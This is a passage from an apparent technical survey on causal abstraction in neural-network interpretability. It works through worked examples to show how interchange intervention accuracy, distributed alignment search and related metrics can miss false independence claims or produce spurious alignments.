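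Felekis and colleagues take the maximum over input distributions within a fixed distance of the observed one, and the average over interventions. This guards against moderate shifts in the data. It would expose the flag only if r were common in some of those distributions.

### Measuring the strength of an arrow

These errors describe a whole model. Janzing and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, proposed a measure for a single arrow. To find the strength of the arrow from A to B, cut it and feed B an independent copy of A, drawn from A's usual distribution. All other arrows stay in place, including any others that leave A. Then compute the relative entropy between the original distribution P and the distribution P′ after the cut:

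strength = Σ P(v) log₂ [P(v) / P′(v)], summed over all states v.

It is 0 if cutting the arrow changes nothing.

In the AND network, cutting the arrow from N₁ to N₂ replaces a with an independent copy a′, so N₂ becomes a′ AND b. If b is 0, N₂ is 0 with or without the cut, so this case contributes nothing to the arrow's strength. If b is 1, N₂ always equals a before the cut but only half the time after it, which contributes log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Since b is 1 half the time, the strength is 0.5 bit.

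This strength equals the 0.5 bit of information that a provides about N₂ given b, but the two quantities differ when the inputs are correlated. If the dataset contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), b already reveals a, so a provides no further information about N₂. The copy a′ is still independent of b, however, and the strength remains 0.5 bit, so the measure detects a mechanism that could not be found from the data alone.

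| | AND network | AND network with rare flag |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the high-level model | 0.25 | 0.00025 |
| Maximum error | 1 | 1 |
| Strength of the arrow from N₁ to N₂ | 0.5 bit | 0.0005 bit |

As the last row shows, arrow strength is itself an average, so it also makes a rarely used arrow look negligible.

Resampling ablation feeds in an independent copy when a researcher applies it to a single connection. Ordinary resampling of a component is cruder because it replaces the value for every component that receives it. Janzing and colleagues score the result by comparing all the variables, whereas researchers who use resampling usually look only at the output. In the AND network, cutting the arrow gives N₂ a wrong value on one run in four and makes the output wrong on one run in eight.

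The measure is awkward to apply to real networks. Their activations are continuous and contain no noise, so B's parents determine its original value exactly, while its value after the cut usually spreads over a range. This makes the relative entropy infinite, so a researcher has to add noise or sort the activations into bins, and the result depends on how they do this.

### A bound on the error of learned models

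Saulus and colleagues learn a high-level model from activations instead of proposing one by hand. They assume that the low-level variables influence one another only through a few hidden factors, which become the high-level variables. They search for factors that predict the activations well. They prove that the average abstraction error is at most a constant multiple of the prediction error, up to an additive constant in their training score.

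The proof traces errors back through the model. A factor is wrong to the extent that the activations feeding it are wrong. Those activations may be wrong because the model predicts them badly or because an earlier factor was wrong. Since the graph has no cycles, the tracing ends after finitely many steps.

The argument assumes that every learned mechanism is *Lipschitz*, meaning that moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than a fixed multiple of that distance. The multiple can be large, and even a multiple of 2 for every mechanism in a simple chain allows squared errors to grow 32-fold from one factor to the next, or by more than 10¹⁵ over ten steps. Many hand-written high-level models contain variables that jump from "no" to "yes" when an activation crosses a threshold, and these variables aren't Lipschitz. The bound also limits only the average error, so errors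 on rare inputs can still be large.

Saulus and colleagues tried the method on five small networks that decide whether a number is divisible by 6. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned factors had an average dependence of 0.72 on relevant concepts, such as divisibility by 2 and by 3, and 0.07 on irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by 5. This is evidence that the factors carry the right information, but not yet that the graph's missing arrows are correct. The paper leaves steering networks through the learned factors to future work. Its proof that the method can recover the right graph assumes graph faithfulness, which deterministic relations can violate.

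### Replacing a unit with a constant

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) simplifies a network by replacing some of its units with constants. Fixing a unit at a constant cuts all its incoming arrows. The next layer then receives the same contribution from the unit on every input, so one can add that contribution to the layer's bias (its built-in offset) and delete the unit. The resulting smaller network computes exactly what the original computes with the unit fixed. It is a runnable version of the independence claim that nothing earlier in the network matters through the deleted unit.

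To choose which units to replace, Asiaee scores each one by

variance of the unit's activation × squared length of its outgoing weights.

If the outputs depend linearly on the unit, this score is the average squared change in the outputs when the unit's mean replaces its value. Like the other averages, it tends to be low for units that rarely act, so they are deleted first. For example, two units might have equal outgoing weights. The first is 1 on one input in a thousand and 0 otherwise, so its variance is about 0.001. The second is 0 on half the inputs and 0.1 on the rest, so its variance is 0.0025. The first unit has the lower score and would be deleted first, even though deleting it causes an error on the one input where it acts that is about 20 times as large as the error from deleting the second.

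The outgoing weights are an important part of the score. In many networks, one can multiply a unit's activation by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing what the network computes. Asiaee rescaled an image classifier's units this way by random amounts, choosing half the units to keep before the rescaling and again after it. The two selections were identical when based on the full score, but overlapped about as much as random selections would when based on variance alone. A method that uses only variance can therefore make different independence claims about two networks that compute the same function.

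Asiaee also links the change in the outputs to interchange intervention accuracy. Let D be the average squared change in the class scores, and suppose that the network's top class always leads the runner-up by at least γ. Then

IIA ≥ 1 − 4D/γ².

With γ = 1 and D = 0.01, the accuracy is at least 96%. With D = 0.25, the bound is 0, so it guarantees nothing. A more general version allows for inputs with a small lead, where a slight change can alter the chosen class.

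In the experiments, the claims quickly became false as Asiaee replaced more units in the last hidden layer of a small image classifier, without retraining it. Under interchange interventions on the remaining units, the smaller and original networks chose the same class 86% of the time with a quarter of the units replaced, 68% with half, and 48% with three quarters.

Retraining hides such failures. Asiaee also removed units from one layer of DeiT-Tiny, a small image transformer, and then trained the pruned networks further. With all six methods of selecting units, including random choice, accuracy ended within 0.7 percentage points of the original 84.6%. With one method, it had fallen to between 2.6% and 4.4% before the extra training. The recovery shows that a smaller network can learn the task, but it isn't evidence that the original network didn't use the removed units.

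### The defence that every model idealises

One could object that this standard is unreasonably strict for explanations. Rubenstein and colleagues write that no model is simply "correct". Their definition concerns whether two models are consistent, and they leave the trade-off between accuracy and complexity to later work. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) defend models that violate abstract invariance, arguing that losing some information may be acceptable if it yields a model that people can understand and compute with. Physicists also ignore friction, and this is not usually criticized as a false independence claim.

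This is a good reason not to reject a high-level model just because it is inexact, but it is a less convincing defence of leaving out an arrow whose strength nobody has measured. A physicist who ignores friction usually knows roughly how large it is and when it starts to matter. A missing arrow, read literally, means an effect of exactly zero, and a reader can't tell whether the researcher measured a small effect or assumed there was none. The insurance example also shows that a coarse variable doesn't force anyone to make a false claim, because the researcher can add the arrow.

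Adding every arrow would often make the explanation too complicated, though, so a useful one will usually have to omit some weak arrows. Researchers should report how weak these are, on which inputs, and under which interventions. How weak an arrow must be before it can be omitted depends on how the explanation will be used. In the network with the rare flag, someone who wants to predict the effects of interventions on typical inputs can safely omit the arrow from V₁ to V₂, but an auditor who sets N₁ to 0 on flagged inputs would find the model's prediction for N₂ wrong half the time.

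## Interchange intervention accuracy and what it leaves untested

On a large network, nobody can check every high-level variable under every intervention in the agreed set, so researchers usually measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which tests a sample of swaps and compares only the final outputs. A high-level model can include a false independence claim and still get a high score, sometimes a perfect one.

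### The formula and a score of 81.25%

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define the score for one high-level variable V at a time. With n possible inputs, it is

IIA(V) = (1/n²) × Σ 1[g(b; V ← V(s)) = f(b; N_V ← N_V(s))],

summed over all ordered pairs of a base b and a source s. Here g is the high-level model, f is the network (with its output translated into the high-level model's terms), and N_V are the activations that stand for V. The arrow means "set to its value on the source", and 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. For real networks n² is far too large, so researchers sample pairs.

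Their example uses the high-level model from the AND network, with V₁ = a, V₂ = b and Y = V₁ AND V₂, but a different network. It has two hidden units:

H₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b
H₂ = 0.05a + 0.5b

The network outputs True if H₁ + H₂ − 1 is above 0. This happens only on the input (1, 1), where the result is 0.05, so its output is correct on all four inputs.

When V₁ is swapped with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, the high-level model takes a = 1 from the source, keeps b = 1 from the base, and predicts True. In the network, H₁ is 0.45 and H₂ is 0.5, so the result is −0.05, which counts as False. Two other pairs give exactly 0, which also counts as False although the prediction is True. V₁ therefore fails on 3 of its 16 ordered pairs. V₂ also fails on 3 of 16, so 26 of the 32 swaps agree and the IIA is 81.25%. The six failures are three combinations of H₁ and H₂, each counted twice, because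 swapping V₁ leaves the two units in the same state as swapping V₂ with the base and source reversed.

Geiger and colleagues then trained the network to give the predicted answer after a swap. One update raised the IIA by almost 19 percentage points, to 100%. It increased the main weights to 0.5012 and 0.5512 and adjusted the threshold, but both cross-weights stayed at 0.05. H₁ therefore still responds to b exactly as much as before, a dependence that the high-level model omits, but the response is too small relative to the new weights to change any answer.

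### Scoring the AND network

In the AND network, N₁ = a, N₂ = b AND N₁, and the output is N₁ AND N₂. The base input is (a, b) and the source input is (a′, b′).

Swaps of V₁ never reveal the error in the output, as noted earlier, so all 16 agree.

Swapping V₂ copies the source's N₂, which is a′ AND b′, into the base run. The network then outputs a AND a′ AND b′, but the predicted output is a AND b′. These differ only when a is 1 and the source is (0, 1), which happens in two of the 16 pairs, so the other 14 swaps agree. Over both variables, the IIA is 30/32, or 93.75%. But the missing arrow from V₁ to V₂ implies that V₁ doesn't affect V₂, which is false whenever b is 1, or for half of all inputs.

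Both failures occur only when the source differs from the base in a, even though the swap concerns b. Many experiments avoid such pairs, because a source that differs from the base only in the variable of interest looks like a cleaner comparison. If only b differs, a′ equals a, so the network outputs a AND b′, as predicted. The IIA is then 100%, but the experiment hasn't tested the hidden arrow. N₂ contains information about a that it shouldn't, but this can't show up when a is the same in both runs.

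The perfect score for V₁ also doesn't test whether V₁ affects V₂. The 2022 definition marginalises out every intermediate variable except V₁ from the high-level model, then compares the network with the result. This reduced model sends a to V₁ and then combines V₁ directly with b. It describes the AND network exactly, but it doesn't contain V₂. It would therefore be a mistake to treat separate scores for V₁ and V₂ as support for a graph that contains both.

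### Only the output counts

Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that the only fact IIA uses about the high-level model is its output after the intervention. The model's variables, mechanisms and graph matter only insofar as they affect that output.

If only the answers matter, a researcher can write down the expected answers without building a high-level model. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher lists the answer labels and adds a rule, such as that after the swap the network should choose the option in the position that was correct for the source input. On MIB, a benchmark for locating causal variables in language models, training on these answers did about as well as training on answers computed by a full high-level algorithm, given the same amount of data and training. If a researcher can get a similar score without proposing any graph,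 the score alone can't be evidence for a particular graph.

The AND network is a small example of this. Suppose we correct the high-level model by adding the arrow from V₁ to V₂, so that V₂ = b AND V₁. The original and corrected models make identical predictions and score 100% on every swap of V₁, and on every swap of V₂ in which the source differs from the base only in b.

They make different predictions for N₂. After a swap of V₁, the original model predicts that V₂ still equals b, but N₂ depends on the new N₁ and becomes b AND a′. These values differ when b = 1 and the source has a′ = 0, which happens in 4 of the 16 pairs. The runs that matched on all 16 outputs therefore match on only 12 of the 16 values of N₂. Checking this only requires recording one more activation during those runs.

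In a real network, someone first has to specify which activations count as V₂ = 1, and computing IIA doesn't require this. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) call the output of their alignment method a "handle". The handle specifies what to change in the network and how, but it doesn't map activations to values. They add that a high IIA supports the alignment on the pairs tested but does not by itself establish an exact or constructive abstraction.

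Geiger and colleagues, in *Causal Abstraction*, show how to build the missing map by running both models on every input and assigning each activation state the value that the high-level variable has on that input. If two inputs produce the same state but require different values, the abstraction fails. The AND network fails this way, because N₂ is 0 on both (0, 0) and (0, 1), while V₂ is 0 on the first and 1 on the second. With real-valued activations, though, two inputs rarely produce exactly the same state, so this check will seldom detect a failure. The map is also undefined for states that no input produces, and a swap may well put a later activation in such a state.

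### Which swaps test which claims

Outputs alone are enough to test the missing arrow. The general definition in *Causal Abstraction* allows swapping several variables at once, each from its own source, and one source can be the base itself. Taking V₂ from the base freezes N₂ at the value it had before N₁ changed. If V₁ has no effect on V₂, freezing V₂ should make no difference to the output.

With (0, 1) as the base, we swap in V₁ from the source (1, 1). If N₂ is not frozen, it rises to 1 along with N₁ and the output is 1, but if we freeze N₂ at 0, the output is 0. The high-level model predicts 1 in both cases, so freezing N₂ reveals a mismatch even though the source differs from the base only in a.

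| Swap | What agreement supports | Agreement in the AND network |
|---|---|---|
| Source identical to base | Ordinary accuracy only | 4 of 4 |
| V₁ from any source | V₁ has the right total effect on the output, and N₁ carries nothing else that matters | 16 of 16 |
| V₂ from any source | The same for V₂ and N₂ | 14 of 16 |
| V₂ from a source with the same b | N₂ carries nothing that matters except b | 7 of 8 |
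| V₁ from any source, N₂ frozen | V₁ does not affect the output through V₂ | 14 of 16 |
| V₁ from any source, N₂ read | V₁ does not affect V₂ | 12 of 16 |

Joint swaps become more important as the number of variables grows. Suppose three activations each copy an input a, and the output is the value held by the majority of them. A high-level model might connect a directly to the output and treat the three copies as having no effect. Swapping any one copy doesn't change the output, because the other two still form a majority, so the IIA is 100% for each. Swapping two copies from a source with a different a does change the output, which the high-level model fails to predict.

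*Causal Abstraction*, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) all allow swaps from several sources. The obstacle to using several is the number of combinations. One example in *Causal Abstraction* is a task with four input variables, each of which can be one of three shapes. This gives 81 possible inputs, 6,561 base–source pairs for swapping one variable, and 531,441 triples for swapping two.

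Running every interchange intervention would still leave two kinds of claim untested. The first kind is about states that no input produces. Lorenz and Tull define an *interchange abstraction* to be weaker than a constructive abstraction, because it covers only the settings of each variable that actual inputs produce. In the two-unit network above, H₁ is always 0, 0.05, 0.45 or 0.5, so no swap shows what happens at 0.3. This matters to someone who plans to steer the network by adding to H₁ instead of copying a value into it.

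The other kind concerns activations that the alignment leaves out, such as M in the earlier copying example. The interchange interventions never overwrite them, so IIA can't show that they are irrelevant.

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) measured how much these gaps matter. They built pairs of valid and invalid explanations for systems whose workings are known, including a simulated gas, logic circuits and a microprocessor, and used them to compare more than thirty metrics. They also constructed six invalid explanations that either match the system's ordinary behaviour or fail only under specific interventions. Across 100 runs of each, interchange intervention accuracy differed significantly between the valid and invalid versions in only two of the six cases.

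Méloux and colleagues' own metric, the *causal abstraction error*, distinguished the valid explanation from the invalid one in all six cases. It intervenes on a random number of high-level variables at once and sometimes also scrambles the activations outside the alignment. Without the scrambling, it missed two cases, a hidden common cause and a leak through an unassigned variable. They designed the cases to be difficult, so two out of six is not an estimate of how often IIA misses errors in practice. In one of the six cases, scrambling pushed the system into unusual states, which made the valid explanation look worse and harder to distinguish from the invalid one.

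### The score depends on the distribution of swaps

Pîslar and colleagues note that causal abstraction theory does not specify which interventions to evaluate. In the AND network, accuracy can range from 0% to 100% depending on this choice. Swapping only V₁ gives 100%, swapping only V₂ gives 87.5%, and swapping V₂ only from (0, 1) into bases with a = 1 gives 0%.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes treating every such score as an estimate of an average over declared distributions of inputs and interventions. In one experiment, Asiaee compressed a hidden layer of a handwritten-digit classifier from 512 units to 256 by merging units, then compared the original and compressed networks under swaps that exchanged each of the 256 coordinates with probability p. The two networks, unchanged between tests, chose the same digit 98.4% of the time at p = 0.1 but only 55.9%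 of the time at p = 0.5.

The score can also depend on how disagreement is measured. In a separate comparison at p = 0.5, counting changed answers gave 67.4%, while a measure based on the full output probabilities gave 57.8%. For p up to 0.2, the difference between the measures was too small to detect.

Once the distribution is fixed, the required number of tests follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any average of independent scores between 0 and 1. To be within ε of the true value with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to run

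n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

tests. For a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.01, δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.01. That gives ln 40 / 0.0002 = 3.689 / 0.0002, or about 18,400 tests.

This is a worst-case figure. Asiaee also uses intervals that narrow faster when the results vary little. For the compressed network at p = 0.1, these needed 342 tests to certify a score of at least 95%, compared with 9,849 for a Hoeffding-type bound. Both bounds remain valid if the researcher checks the results along the way and stops as soon as they are good enough, whereas the simple formula above is valid only if n is fixed in advance.

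Even 18,400 tests can miss a rare failure. In the earlier version of the AND network, a flag r is set on one input in a thousand. If we swap V₁ and V₂ equally often with random bases and sources, a failure requires a swap of V₂, a base with a = 1, and a flagged source with a′ = 0 and b′ = 1. This happens on average once in 16,000 swaps. A researcher who runs 18,400 swaps will see no failure about a third of the time, and will otherwise report an IIA of about 99.99%.

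It takes about 3/p tests to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs with probability p, which is 48,000 tests here. Méloux and colleagues confirmed on small transformers compiled from known programs that the number of tests needed grew in proportion to the rarity of the error and did not depend on the size of the transformer.

An alternative to sampling interventions at random is to search for failures. Asiaee shows how to do this without distorting the score, by giving less weight to the interventions that the search oversamples. However, a sampler that learned from earlier failures needed more tests than plain random sampling in two comparisons. It needed a median of 118 tests against 88 to show that a score was below 70%, and 3,800 against 1,217 to certify a score above 90%. Asiaee also states that the method only makes the estimate reliable, and does not establish whether the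 explanation captures the network's causal structure.

### A score of 0.78 and a missing variable

Intermediate scores are hard to interpret because they don't show where the failures are. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute

o₅ = (o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃,

where each of o₁, o₂ and o₃ records whether two particular tokens in the input match (or, for o₁ and o₂, differ) and is true half the time. The network reached 99.7% accuracy. They deliberately started with a high-level model that was too simple, containing only the output variable o₅, and used a learned search to find directions in the activations that could stand for it. At the final token position they found a near-perfect alignment. They also found one at an earlier position, in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78.

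To find out what the 0.78 meant, they did the following:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Choose an alignment to examine, here the one in layer 7.
3. Draw a graph with the inputs as nodes, and connect two inputs if swapping between them gives the predicted output in both directions. Then look for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group.

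Finding the largest fully connected group in a graph is intractable in general, so they relaxed the requirement to 98% and grew groups greedily from the ten best-connected inputs.

o₁ AND o₂ was false for almost all inputs in the resulting group and true for almost all the others. When o₁ AND o₂ is false, o₅ equals o₃. The layer 7 activations therefore seem to represent o₃, which equals o₅ on three quarters of inputs.

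A short calculation supports this reading. Suppose the layer-7 directions encode only o₃, while o₁ AND o₂ reaches the output by another route. After a swap, the network combines the source's o₃ with the base's o₁ AND o₂. If the source's o₃ is true, the output is true and matches the prediction. If it is false, the output matches only when o₁ AND o₂ has the same value in the base and the source, which has probability (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 5/8. The expected IIA is ½ + ½ × 5/8 = 81.25%, close to the observed 0.78. This matches the score in the first example only by coincidence. A clean representation of o₃ would therefore produce about the same score as the one that looks like a noisy representation of o₅. The false independence claim was that the input affects the output only through these directions.

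Li and colleagues then added o₄ = o₁ AND o₂ as a variable, found a near-perfect alignment for it, and repeated the procedure on a weaker alignment in layer 5, which separated out o₁. They conclude that the network computes (o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃ rather than the logically equivalent (o₁ OR o₃) AND (o₂ OR o₃). The near-perfect alignment for o₄ is good evidence for this, but also searching for alignments for o₁ OR o₃ and o₂ OR o₃ would test the alternative more directly.

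A high score within a group is guaranteed on the inputs used to form it, because the procedure selects inputs whose swaps succeed. The classifier helps because it can be checked on new inputs. A high score is also easier to get in some groups than in others. When o₁ AND o₂ is true, o₅ is always true, so every swap within that group predicts the same answer. Li and colleagues got a similar result when they searched Llama 3.1 8B for a representation of the language spoken in a city. The overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so the 98% mostly shows that the swap doesn't disrupt the model.

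The method also requires a researcher to supply the task and an initial hypothesis. Li and colleagues tested it mainly on hypotheses with one variable. They expect small errors to add up when several variables interact, making large groups with a high IIA harder to find.

### The case for a graded measure

There are still good reasons to report a graded score. Geiger and colleagues observed in 2022 that a perfect IIA is rare in complex networks, and argued that the higher the score, the more justified we are in reasoning about the high-level model instead of the network. *Causal Abstraction* adds that the right measure depends on the purpose. A safety case may need a perfect explanation on some inputs but allow errors on others, and researchers can choose the distribution of swaps accordingly.

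This argument works well for predicting the outcomes of swaps. If the IIA is 95% on a stated distribution, the high-level model correctly predicts the outcomes of 95% of swaps from that distribution, even if it is wrong about the network's internal structure. Ordinary accuracy doesn't measure how well the model predicts these outcomes.

Interchange intervention accuracy works less well for judging independence claims, because a higher score doesn't always mean a smaller error. The two-unit network scored 81.25% before retraining, though its cross-weights were only about a tenth as large as its main weights. The AND network scores 93.75%, though N₁ completely overrides b whenever N₁ is 0.

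IIA also needs a baseline. Consider a high-level model that always outputs False, which implies that nothing affects the output. In the two-unit network before retraining, only one of the 16 combinations of H₁ and H₂ produces True, so this model agrees with the network on 30 of 32 swaps. It scores 93.75%, compared with 81.25% for the model that computes AND, even though it gets the ordinary input (1, 1) wrong. After retraining, the always-False model scores 75% and the AND model 100%. The AND model therefore moves from 12.5 points below the baseline to 25 points above it, while its IIA rises by only 18.75 points. Computing the baseline requires no additional runs of the network.

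## When the search for an alignment creates the variables it finds

Interchange intervention accuracy scores a given alignment, but nobody knows the right alignment for a real network in advance. Researchers therefore search for one, usually by keeping whichever alignment makes the most swaps succeed. A high score is partly a product of this search. The search can find "variables" that the network doesn't use, even in a network that has learned nothing.

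### Rotate, swap, rotate back

The standard method is *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions, k, to stand for the high-level variable.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and multiply both activation vectors by a rotation matrix R, which expresses them in new coordinates.
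3. Replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source.
4. Rotate back and let the later layers run.
5. Compare the output with the high-level model's prediction, and adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Repeat for many pairs of inputs.

When k is 1, the first row of R is a direction **v** of length 1, and steps 2 to 4 amount to

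**h**_new = **h**_base + (**v**·**h**_source − **v**·**h**_base) **v**.

The rotation solves a real problem. Suppose a network computes AND from two inputs, each 0 or 1, with the hidden units

H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and outputs True if H₁ + H₂ is above 1.8. Only (1, 1) reaches that, with 1.88. If we copy H₁ from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1), the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is False, although the high-level model predicts True. But the hidden units are just the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate them back, swap the first coordinate, and rotate forward again, the sum is 1.88 and the output is True. The first swap failed only because it used individual neurons.

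DAS also did better than a search over groups of neurons, with a best IIA of 100% against 60%. Both were tested on a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both.

The same paper also shows that a perfect IIA can mislead. It describes an experiment on BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another when they differ in a single word. DAS found directions in layer 9 that matched a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal", again with an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation split these directions almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. At layer 9, BERT had stored both words but hadn't yet compared them, so the comparison happened later than the perfect score suggested. The equality variables in the small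 network did not split in this way.

### How Alpaca compares a price with two bounds

Later in 2023, *Interpretability at Scale* applied DAS to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters, using a version of the method that also learns the number of dimensions. The prompt asked Alpaca to say yes only if an item's cost was between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. The paper compared four high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly.

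| Intermediate variables | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the two bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The pair of bounds | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The paper concluded that Alpaca uses Boolean variables for the two comparisons. The alignments also carried over to new settings. The search learned one alignment for the lower bound with the range 5.49–8.49, and it scored 0.95 on the range 2.51–5.51, which suggests that it tracks the comparison rather than particular prices. Alignments for both bounds scored 0.83 when the prompt began with irrelevant text, and 0.83 when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

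This is good evidence that Alpaca's activations contain the results of the comparisons, but weaker evidence that two separate variables produce the answer. The high-level model has no arrow between its two Booleans, and the method guarantees this independence at the chosen layer because the search assigns the Booleans to perpendicular parts of one activation vector. Overwriting one part therefore can't change the other.

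The task also makes it hard to test how the variables combine, because no price is both below the lower bound and above the upper one. If the base price is too low, it must be below the upper bound, so changing the first Boolean to true should always give "yes". Changing it from true to false should always give "no". So whenever a swap changes this Boolean, the predicted answer depends only on its new value. Directions that simply pushed Alpaca towards "yes" or "no" whenever the two inputs differed on the lower bound would pass all these swaps, even if Alpaca normally computed its answer differently.

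### A direction made of two unrelated ones

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a search can find such a push. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

**h** = (x, 0, x)
output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output depends on the input only through the third unit. The first unit is *disconnected*, meaning it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0.

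The direction **v** = (1, 1, 0)/√2 mixes the first two units and leaves out the third. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along **v** adds (2, 2, 0) to the base's hidden state, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if h₃ had been swapped. The swap takes half the difference between the inputs, measured at the disconnected unit, and adds it to the dormant unit, whose value the network then doubles. The outputs match for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100%.

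Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the name that occurs only once. They used DAS to search for a direction that encodes which name comes first. The searches covered the hidden activations of the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and, separately, the residual stream after that layer. They measured how much each swap reduced the gap between GPT-2's scores for the right and wrong names. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name scored higher on average.

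| What they swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

For the MLP, the disconnected part consists of directions that the output weights map to zero, which span at least 2,304 of the layer's 3,072 dimensions. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues used a proxy, the directions that three important attention heads don't read.

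The MLP direction had a large effect, but most of that effect depended on activity that normally can't reach the output. Swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned. They expect such directions in most MLPs between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

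### Whether this is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions exist but reject the word "illusion". A network's earlier layers can make its activations vary in directions that later layers cancel, so even a genuine representation can have a large disconnected part.

They illustrate this with h₃, the unit that carries the signal in the copying network. Its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping along the connected part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction would count as illusory by this test.

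The result depends on whether we rescale the connected part. Its length is less than 1, so using it without rescaling shrinks the swap, and h₃ then keeps 20% of its effect while the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 keeps 40%. If we first rescale the connected part to length 1, as a swap along a direction normally requires, both keep 100%. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but in this network rescaling removes the discrepancy. The test can't distinguish a good alignment from a bad one at either scale because this network has only one connected direction. GPT-2 has many connected directions, and there the test does separate the MLP from the residual stream.

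Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of swaps, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a preference can halve without changing behaviour, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 usually prefers the right name by about 33 to 1, and reducing the log-odds by 46.7% would leave roughly 6.5 to 1. This is a substantial effect for a single direction in a layer that otherwise contributes little.

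Their criticism is more convincing for a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues searched GPT-2 XL for directions that change a remembered fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. A high-level model that just returns the source's answer would fit equally well. This objection doesn't apply to the name task, where the test sentences used new names, objects and templates.

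The two groups agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 and got an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They are right that the MLP direction is a genuine discovery about what an intervention can do. But the results from swapping the whole MLP and from using random weights are strong evidence that the direction is misleading about what GPT-2 does on ordinary inputs. A large disconnected part is a reason to suspect a direction, but isn't enough on its own to show that it misleads.

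### Maps that can fit anything

DAS considers only rotations, but the theory of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any invertible map from activations to new coordinates is allowed, then any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions.

One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations (*input-injectivity*). Another is that the activations can be set to produce any possible output (*output-surjectivity*). The definition of abstraction also requires the network and the algorithm to give the same outputs on ordinary inputs.

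This is enough because a swap combines some coordinates from the source with the rest from the base, and usually no input produces that combination. An unrestricted map can therefore send it to almost any activation state, including one that makes the network give the predicted answer. Injectivity ensures that the map can treat different inputs differently, and surjectivity ensures that a suitable state exists. The map itself then carries out the algorithm, so the match is not evidence of how the network computes.

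This also happens in practice. Randomly initialised language models can't do the name task, but with nonlinear maps they reached an IIA of 100% on it. The smallest Pythia language models can't do the task either, and they also matched the algorithm. A network that gets ordinary inputs wrong can still score 100% because a swap is certain to preserve the network's own answer only when the base and source are identical, which is rare in random pairs.

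Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly. If they allow any map, the score becomes meaningless, and no principle determines how complex a map to allow between these extremes. The complexity of the map may still be informative, since Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training progressed.

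### Parasite features

Linear maps can also create the variables they find, according to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes alignments that connect two directions with separate roles in the network. A *discriminative direction* separates inputs by some feature, such as the gender of a sentence's subject. A *steering direction* controls some aspect of the output, such as whether the next verb is singular or plural. A *parasite feature* reads from the first and writes to the second, so the verb's number seems to depend on the subject's gender.

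They prove that an invertible linear map can do this under three conditions:

- **Steerability.** There is a steering direction with a threshold t. The network gives one output whenever the activations project above t on this direction, and the other whenever they project below −t.
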